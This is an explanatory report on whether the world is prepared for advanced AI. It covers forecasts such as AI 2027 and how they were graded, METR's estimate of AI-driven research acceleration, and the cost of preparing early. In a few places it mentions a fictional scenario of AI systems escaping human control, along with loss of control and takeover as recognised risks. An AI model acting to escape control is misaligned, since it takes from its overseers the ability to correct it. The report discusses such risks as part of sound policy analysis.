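# Is the world prepared for advanced AI, even if near-term forecasts are only partly right?

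## What do "prepared" and "partly right" mean here?

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work, or comes close enough to have similar effects. Many people who follow the subject doubt that it will arrive within a few years. Many of these doubters still think that governments, laws, companies and the public are unprepared for its effects, and that this matters even if forecasts of rapid change are only partly right.

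In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reviewed a 2025 story in which AI systems build their own successors and escape human control. He highly doubted that human-level AI would come in three years but could not rule it out in ten, and he wrote, "We certainly aren't prepared now". A blog post on the same story, *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), also rates it unlikely but treats the objection to its dates as minor. People who expect advanced AI soon say much the same about readiness. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told an audience in New Delhi that the world was not prepared for the speed of AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026). (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's usual name for roughly what "advanced AI" means, though definitions vary widely.) Altman's company raises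 money on the belief that such systems are near, which is one of Marcus's complaints, so the doubters' testimony is worth more here.

Doubt about dates is also a matter of degree. An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will be reached, best given as a range of probabilities. Helen Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a chance of just over 10% that advanced AI would come by 2036. The range of forecasts has moved a long way since. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* puts Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at one end, because he expected something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" almost certainly by 2030. It puts the researcher Ege Erdil at the other end, with a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*,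 a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Someone who joins a civil service today could still be working there in 2040 or 2045.

### The four parts of a forecast

A forecast of technological change has four parts that can each be wrong independently: the direction of the change, its date, its mechanism, and the size of its effect.

Forecasts about accountants in the 1990s were wrong about the direction of change. People expected spreadsheet software to wipe out the profession. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that the software instead took over routine number-crunching and accountants moved into advisory work. With driverless cars, the date was wrong. Marcus recalls promises in 2012 that everyone would have one by 2017, but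 when he wrote, they ran in about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities.

Forecasters who agree on the direction and date of change can still disagree widely about its size. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the policy research organisation RAND, cites a panel whose median expert expects AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century". The study also describes forecasts of "transformative AI", meaning a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often translate such a change into economic growth ten times faster than today's. A finance ministry would plan very differently for these two outcomes.

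The best-known failure of mechanism comes from medicine. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do a radiologist's work better than people within five years, or ten at most, and that hospitals should stop training new ones. The reasoning ran from software that reads scans well to a profession that nobody needs. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports several places where that chain broke:

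- Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some carry out procedures.
- Medicare and Medicaid, the big American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.
- It is unclear how anyone could hold an AI system responsible for a missed diagnosis.
- AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster, which helped to raise demand. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

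The number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% over the decade. The case shows that a machine can get good at the central task of a job without eliminating the job. Ageing patients and wider health insurance account for some of the growth, so it is not evidence that AI creates jobs for radiologists.

*Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that Hinton told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about timing but not direction. Herpfer says the exact opposite of the prediction happened. They disagree because Hinton is judging the prediction by the skill of the software and Herpfer by the number of people employed. Hinton's reading is rather generous to himself, since advice to stop training radiologists is advice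 about jobs. Calling a forecast "partly right" has no meaning until someone says which quantity the forecast was about.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues split the arrival of a technology into three stages, which gives a way to sort those quantities. Capability begins when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when widely used products and workflows include that ability. Social change begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. Under this scheme, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct.

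Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first demonstration into everyday use across the economy, lies between the first stage and the third. It faces obstacles that better software alone does not remove, such as payment rules and open questions of liability in radiology. It can also be slow. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues warn against applying that figure to AI, because companies can distribute software almost instantly, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and sufficiently capable systems might help with their own adoption. The history of electricity is a reason to expect some delay with AI, but it is weak evidence of how long that delay will be.

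Surveys support the same conclusion, though less firmly than their numbers suggest. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap to deployment, because they read full automation as requiring economic adoption as well as capability. Some of the gap probably comes from wording, since framing the same milestone differently moves answers by 10 to 15 years. The median for full automation also fell by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which makes it too unstable for long-term planning such as designing a pension system.

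The stages matter for preparation because they bring different dangers. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack is dangerous once a few malicious people have it, long before most offices have changed how they work. Effects on employment come later, and governments can watch them develop. So a forecaster who is right about capability but badly wrong about social change may still be right about the earliest danger.

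In December 2026 capability is well ahead of the other two stages. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now carry out long projects with little supervision. In parts of mathematics they have passed skilled people. OpenAI's models have proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In software, one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days (Jarred Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, July 2026). The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%,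 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), so it still falls short on most projects. Reliability lags behind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) posed 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeats and close variants.

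Deployment is wide but uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) estimates that over half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Social change is harder to see. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves, which is close to what Herpfer concluded from radiology.

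### Preparedness, prevention and resilience

Preparedness means having, before a foreseeable event happens, the knowledge, legal powers, people, money and rehearsed plans needed to handle it. The idea comes from disaster management, for which an expert working group of United Nations member states drew up a standard vocabulary in 2016. In practice, the group says, preparedness consists of contingency plans, stockpiles, arrangements for coordination, evacuation and public information, and training and field exercises, backed by institutions, laws and budgets. The group uses "readiness" more narrowly, for the ability to respond quickly and appropriately when needed. An agency with a good plan can still lack readiness if nobody has practised it.

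Prevention, preparedness and resilience are different. For floods, prevention is an embankment that keeps the river out, and preparedness is an evacuation plan and a store of supplies in case the water comes over it. Resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock, which for a flooded town means keeping basic services running and returning to normal. With AI, a company practises prevention when it refuses to release a model because it could help someone make a biological weapon. A health agency is prepared if it has rehearsed its response to an engineered disease and has the legal authority to carry it out. A hospital has some resilience if it can keep treating patients while a cyberattack has shut down its records.

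Strength in one part of preparedness does not make up for weakness in another. The United Nations vocabulary uses "residual risk" for the danger that remains after effective measures are in place, and the working group says countries must maintain the capacity to respond to it. A country could have AI companies with excellent safeguards and still have nobody responsible for acting when a safeguard fails.

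The vocabulary borrowed from disaster planning fits AI imperfectly. The United Nations definition of preparedness covers "likely, imminent or current disasters", and a sceptic can fairly say that a loss of control over AI is none of these. An event can be foreseeable without being likely, and people disagree about how much money and effort such an event deserves. Floods also recede, whereas mass unemployment, or the capture of a government by whoever controls the best AI, might not end. The nearest category in the United Nations list is the slow-onset disaster, such as drought or rising sea levels, which may not begin on any single day.

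Most of the practical argument depends on lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. American radiologists, for example, often spend five or six years in residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. If hospitals decided now to train more of them and opened new places in the summer of 2027, the first would finish in 2032 or 2033. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped training radiologists, new ones would have stopped arriving in the early 2020s. Hospitals that then changed their minds would have waited another five years or more for the next ones.

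If a law, an inspectorate or a stockpile takes *L* years to put in place and work starts today, it will be ready in time only if advanced AI is more than *L* years away. The chance of being too late is therefore the chance that advanced AI arrives within *L* years, which cannot be read from a forecast's median date alone. Suppose two forecasters both put the median at 2047, but one sees a 3% chance of advanced AI in the next five years and the other a 20% chance. They disagree almost sevenfold about the risk that a five-year measure started now will finish too late. Experts cannot agree on these probabilities, a condition that planners call deep uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including heads of leading AI laboratories, expect human-level AI within one to four years, which would be too soon for any measure that takes five.

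RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a summary of the organisation's work on advanced AI, concludes that the tools and plans for a crisis must exist long before it begins. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too soon may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Who has to be prepared, and for what

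The dangers that recur in the literature are misuse, loss of control, job loss and concentrated power. Misuse covers using AI for fraud, cyberattacks or making biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues class this as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. They treat labour market effects as a systemic risk, which arises from wide use even when every system works as intended. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "power-concentrating mechanisms" alongside AI takeover as grand challenges.

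Each of these falls on different people. Legislatures have to give some authority the power to inspect or halt a dangerous model, and to decide how taxes and welfare would work if wages fell. Emergency services, which the United Nations defines as including civil protection, police and fire services, would deal with the immediate results of an attack or an out-of-control system. AI companies see a new capability before anyone else, so early warning depends heavily on what they measure and whom they tell. Ordinary companies have to keep operating when attackers have better tools. Workers need a way to get through a period without their old income, and perhaps their old occupation. The public has to judge what governments and companies propose to do with AI, and in a democracy it is also the last check on anyone who would use AI to hold on to power.

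Preparing for one of these dangers can make another worse. Keeping the strongest models in a few trusted hands is an obvious defence against misuse, but it also concentrates power. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, calls a future controlled by either AI or a small unelected group bad even if everybody is well off. Because of this concern, the post is wary of restrictions that reduce competition between AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a select few, though it accepts some restrictions for safety.

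## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The AI forecast with the fullest public record is *AI 2027*, the story that Marcus reviewed. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. By the end of 2027 they are superintelligent, far better than people at almost everything. The team included many figures, such as revenues and test scores, so that people could check the story later, and has done much of the checking itself through an organisation called the AI Futures Project.

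Most of the team always expected events to move more slowly than the story, so a critic who shows that they have done so is not contradicting the team's expectations. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of its members, explains that Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 by publication, though he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The post suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there was roughly a four-in-five chance that events would move more slowly.

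### How the story has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the numerical predictions in the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. It gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. The average pace was about 0.65.

The story covers about 32 months, from publication to the end of 2027. At 0.65 times the story's pace, the same events would take about 49 months (32 / 0.65), which moves the ending to about May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted date for the ending was about mid-2030.

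The average depends on how the graders weight the figures. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and weighting every figure equally would have given an average of 0.75. The AI Futures Project averaged by category instead, so that computing power would not dominate. It was grading its own forecasts and had a motive to choose the more flattering method, but it chose the one that gave a lower average.

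OpenAI's annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) reached about $20 billion, close to the story's prediction of $18 billion. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was much slower than predicted. The story had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. "Uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI developers' work, was also behind the prediction, mainly because the team had come to believe that AI helped developers less in early 2025 than the story assumed. Most of the descriptive passages were fairly accurate. For example, the story described AI agents in 2025 that looked impressive in chosen examples and bungled tasks in practice. But it gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas the real leaders were within about two months of each other.

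By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the average pace at about 0.75, with a range of 0.7 to 0.9 depending on the method. The estimate may have risen partly because the team stopped counting its predictions about mid-2025 test scores, which included the slow SWE-bench result, and about computing power in late 2025.

The story's worst numerical miss was its prediction that AI would become a much more prominent public issue. The survey the team used to measure this showed no change, though the team wonders whether it picked a poor survey. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese Communist Party merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the team saw no sign that this had happened. The technical estimate in the same part of the story was nearly right. It had Chinese models trailing the best American ones by about six months, and the gap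 was seven.

### How the team's dates moved

The team has also published its own forecasts, separate from the story, and revised them several times. They use different milestones, which news reports tend to run together:

- An **Automated Coder** exists when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A **Superhuman AI Researcher** exists when such a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
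- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Automated Coder (median) | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo: late 2029; Lifland: early 2032 | | |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 | | Medians about 1.5 years earlier than in January |
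| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 | |
| November 2026 | | All: likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

During 2025, the team and other forecasters moved their dates later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds of full automation of AI research before 2028, on the grounds that most routes to it now needed a fairly large breakthrough. The 2026 updates reversed this shift.

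New data drove part of the April revision. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human professional. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4 in Kokotajlo's forecast and 4.5 in Lifland's. Kokotajlo also changed his requirement for an Automated Coder from managing tasks that take a person three years to managing tasks that take one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change reflects his judgement about what the measurements mean, and another forecaster could look at the same model and keep the three-year requirement.

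For August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method built on uplift. If AI makes programmers twice as fast, uplift is 2, and the gain over working without AI is 2 − 1 = 1. The simplest version of the method assumes that this gain doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, with the gain (uplift minus 1) doubling every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. On these guesses, the gain grows from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

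The weakest input to the formula is how much AI multiplies programmers' productivity today. An earlier METR study estimated a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to join a trial that might deny it to them. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the average answer was 4. With everything else unchanged, the formula gives an arrival date for the Automated Coder of May 2029 with a factor of 1.2 and September 2027 with a factor of 4. Forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore differ by 20 months because they disagree about how much AI helps programmers now.

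The ranges around the medians were very wide. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. The August forecasts assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as the technology allowed, with no government slowing them down. The team had not applied that assumption consistently before, so the rows of the table are only roughly comparable.

### METR's estimate and the errors in the other direction

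Kokotajlo felt somewhat more confident in August because several methods gave him similar dates. Less than three months later, new evidence did not match what the model behind those dates had predicted.

A small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models lowered the estimate to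 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The team estimated that AI-driven acceleration was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though in the summer it had been one of the measures that lagged well behind that scenario. Anyone who pushed their forecast dates back because of that lag would have done so shortly before the evidence pointed the other way.

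Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. AI capability grows through more computing power and better methods for using it. If each used to supply half the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, tripling the output with no extra computing power takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times for the start of such a speed-up, and guesses about ten today because the easier discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The closeness of the two figures is suggestive, but Cotra's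 rests on several assumptions that build on one another, and the staff's rests on their own impressions.

Some evidence for the acceleration comes from outside Anthropic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found strong evidence of it on three of four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). The group attributed the acceleration to "reasoning models", which work through a problem step by step before answering. There is much less evidence that AI is now causing most of the acceleration. In the spring, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. METR's redacted evidence is the main reason to think this has changed.

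Some readers of the November update agreed with its direction but thought the change was too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worried that people were treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also asked why anyone had needed METR to tell them about the acceleration, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing it for months. Both complaints seem right. One company's index over a single year is weak evidence for moving a forecast by a year or more, and a forecast that moves that far because of it was probably too confident before.

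### Other forecasters' records

A single team's record could be luck. AI Digest ran a broader test by asking 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the answers. Most respondents had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
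|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
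| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast the scores fairly well, though they were furthest off on hacking. They were much worse at forecasting consequences. They predicted little more than half the actual revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, threefold growth, at the optimistic end of their assumptions, would have given only $19.2 billion. They also gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger from medium to high, which it did within the year. This is the survey's most worrying result for anyone preparing against misuse, because even a group unusually concerned about AI expected that danger to come later than it did.

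The annual *State of AI Report* ends with about ten predictions for the following year, which its writers grade in the next edition. By their own grading, the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 produced 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Counting a partial hit as half, the predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on the behaviour of the AI industry, 63% on research, and 38% on both geopolitics and investment, though those last two categories had only four predictions each. The writers say their misses were about "timing, more than direction". For example, in 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

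Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two years later, computing power had grown roughly as the essay projected, and investment had exceeded its projection. Aschenbrenner also expected open-source models, which anyone can download, to fall behind while American companies kept a lasting lead through secret methods. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were perhaps three to six months behind. This error is serious because much of the essay's security advice assumes that secrecy can hold rivals back for years.

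Older forecasts based on computing power had the opposite weakness. Cotra's influential 2020 model put the median for AGI at around 2050. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong quotes a retrospective on that model and a related one by the researcher Tom Davidson. According to the retrospective, both models came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but they assumed that better methods would raise efficiency by 30% a year, when the real figure was 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and 200% multiplies it by 243, so a forecast can be decades out even if its estimates of spending and hardware are right.

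### What surveys of AI researchers add

The large surveys of AI researchers cover many more people, but their answers are the least stable. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. A 13-year shift in one year reflects the unreliability of the earlier answer more than that year's research. Surveys also tend to show a "moving horizon", in which respondents put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, though the data on this are limited.

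Specialists disagree just as widely about narrower questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them put the chance at about 81%, and another quarter put it at only 30%.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues treat the agreement between surveys, prediction sites and computing models as stronger evidence than any one of them alone. That is reasonable for the direction of the change, but the methods are not very independent, because the researchers, the site's users and the modellers all see the same product releases and read many of the same forecasts.

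### Why Erdil expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has looked at much the same progress and reached a later date. After METR's report came out, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation in the debate Dwarkesh Patel published. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

The disagreement with Lifland is largely about how well test scores indicate the ability to do whole jobs. Epoch AI explains that someone who thinks they are a poor guide can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect a long wait before AI can do whole jobs. RE-Bench, for example, tests research skills on tidy problems with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. METR's doubling also applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026),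 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, finds it unclear how well the trend extends to more complex work.

The wait could also be long if extra labour cannot always make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, as Cotra's calculation assumes it can. Researchers who think ten times faster would then spend most of their time waiting for results. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against such a delay in 2027 but only weak evidence about the 2030s. Full automation also depends on factories, robots and regulators, which may move slowly however good the software becomes.

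The argument about tidy tests has weakened somewhat during 2026, because the Remote Labor Index uses real paid projects and the best result on it has risen steeply in about a year. Erdil could fairly reply that the best agent still falls short on most of those projects.

One year of accurate forecasts cannot settle when human-level machines will arrive. Respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected them by 2030 forecast AI progress in 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later. Those with the later dates did slightly better, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

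### Which signals deserve trust

Sarma and colleagues identify three inputs that help predict AI progress: trends in computing power, investment, and "scaling laws", the regular relationship between the resources used to train a model and its performance. The case is strongest for computing power, because the amount used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010 and depends on chips and buildings that companies have to order in advance. Investment is a less independent signal, because the companies that spend the most also make the boldest predictions, and some may be spending only because they fear a rival will develop advanced AI first.

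Sarma and colleagues trust exact dates much less. In some models that forecast from computing power, a small change in the assumptions moves the predicted date by decades. Prediction sites have a good record on short-term questions with clear answers, but nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of AGI against its arrival. Test scores help until companies start training for the test or the questions leak into the training data, so Sarma and colleagues want outside bodies to keep writing new tests. They consider the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research the most relevant indicator for sudden gains, but it is also the hardest one for outsiders to see, as the redactions in METR's report show.

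Forecasters have been right about the direction of AI progress, since AI has kept improving quickly at the things they expected. Their forecasts of computing power have been mostly accurate over several years, and their forecasts of test scores have been reasonably accurate over one year. Their dates for large milestones have not been reliable. For example, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved two years earlier between January and August 2026. Economic forecasts have been too low for AI companies' revenue, which has far exceeded expectations, and too high for AI's effect on demand for radiologists, who are still sought after.

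When forecasters have been wrong about how people would react to AI, they have mostly expected too strong a reaction. *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents both predicted that the public would become much more concerned about AI than surveys show. *AI 2027* also predicted a Chinese national project, which did not appear, and that leading companies would by now have protected themselves against criminal hackers and disgruntled insiders. The *AI 2027* team judges that Anthropic and OpenAI have not done so. For most of the period, these forecasters expected technical advances somewhat too early, but they overestimated society's response by more.

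## Does the case for preparing hold if the forecasts are partly wrong?

Unreliable dates weaken the case for preparing only as far as the case rests on a date. People who argue for preparation usually rely on four claims:

1. Advanced AI could plausibly have very large effects.
2. Many of the measures that would help take years to put in place.
3. Anyone who waits for certainty before starting will use up those years.
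4. Preparing too early costs less than being caught out.

Even the best-known critics of short timelines, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, support the claim about large effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. The argument requires only that such effects are plausible, a much weaker claim than that they will come soon.

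Government measures often take a long time to put in place. Sarma and colleagues point out that better unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and benefits that workers can carry between jobs all take years of legislative and administrative work. Routine procedures can cause delay even in an emergency. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the American drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator has to give 15 days' public notice of such meetings. But some measures are quick, and the argument for acting early doesn't apply to those a government could take in a week when needed.

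Waiting a year may show that a measure is unnecessary or badly designed, but only if the evidence arrives by then. Sarma and colleagues expect some disputes to last until events settle them. For example, economists cannot yet tell whether AI's small effect on national statistics means that AI is spreading slowly or that companies are still reorganising before a large gain.

The claim about costs is the weakest of the four. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked and revised it, present both sides. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm could be severe and obvious. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway. But early action also takes money from present problems, and bad rules do harm that is hard to see. The claim holds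 for hiring people who can test AI models, but not for Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, which was also a way of preparing for AI. It therefore has to be checked separately for each measure.

### What a later date does to the argument

An illustrative example shows how much the date matters. Suppose that a measure takes four years to put in place, and that the chance of advanced AI arriving, if it has not already done so, is the same every year. If the median wait is *m* years, the chance that it is still absent halves every *m* years, so the chance that it arrives within four years is

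1 − 2^(−4/*m*)

A measure that takes four years to prepare will be ready in year 4 if a government starts now, but not until year 8 if it waits four years.

| Median wait | AI arrives before year 4 | AI arrives between years 4 and 8 | AI arrives after year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| 6 years | 37% | 23% | 40% |
| 14 years | 18% | 15% | 67% |

An early start helps only if AI arrives between years 4 and 8, because the government's choice wouldn't change whether the measure was ready for an earlier or later arrival. Starting early is therefore worthwhile if the extra cost is less than the probability of arrival in those years multiplied by the loss the measure would avert. For a loss of $10 billion, the extra cost would have to be below about $1.9 billion if the median time until AI arrives is two years, $2.3 billion if it is six and $1.5 billion if it is 14.

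The calculation is different for a measure that could be working within weeks. Delaying it by four years leaves the country exposed for all four, so starting now is worthwhile if the cost is below 75%, 37% or 18% of the loss.

Six years is close to the Metaculus median for AGI, and 14 is Erdil's median for full automation. Moving the date from six years to 14 cuts the value of an early start by about half for the quick measure and by a little over a third for the slow one, so a later date weakens the case for starting early but doesn't remove it. A very early date also weakens the case for slow measures, because a four-year project would probably finish too late if advanced AI is expected in two years.

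The constant yearly chance is a simplification, and someone who shares Erdil's median might put well under 18% on the next four years.

### A century of progress in a decade

The example treats the arrival of AI as one event with a fixed loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the hard part would be the years afterward, because AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They illustrate the pace by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. The bombing of Hiroshima would come three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, though the people making the decisions would think no faster than they did in 1962.

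The argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends mean companies could run 25 times as many equally capable AI "researchers" each year, a growth rate of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate. This growth matters little while AI does a small share of research. But once AI's total research effort matches that of people, the combined total starts to grow at nearly AI's rate.

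Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers make the easier discoveries first and people working on a problem at the same time often duplicate each other's work. After allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take a 600-fold rise in research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

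| Research effort | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | 1.9-fold | 600-fold |
| Needed with the allowance for experiments and equipment | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative case | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive case | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, where companies can no longer make their training runs any larger and AI does not set off a cycle of improving itself, research effort still grows far more than the argument requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse give such a cycle only about even odds, and a reader who thinks runaway self-improvement is a fantasy has not refuted their argument.

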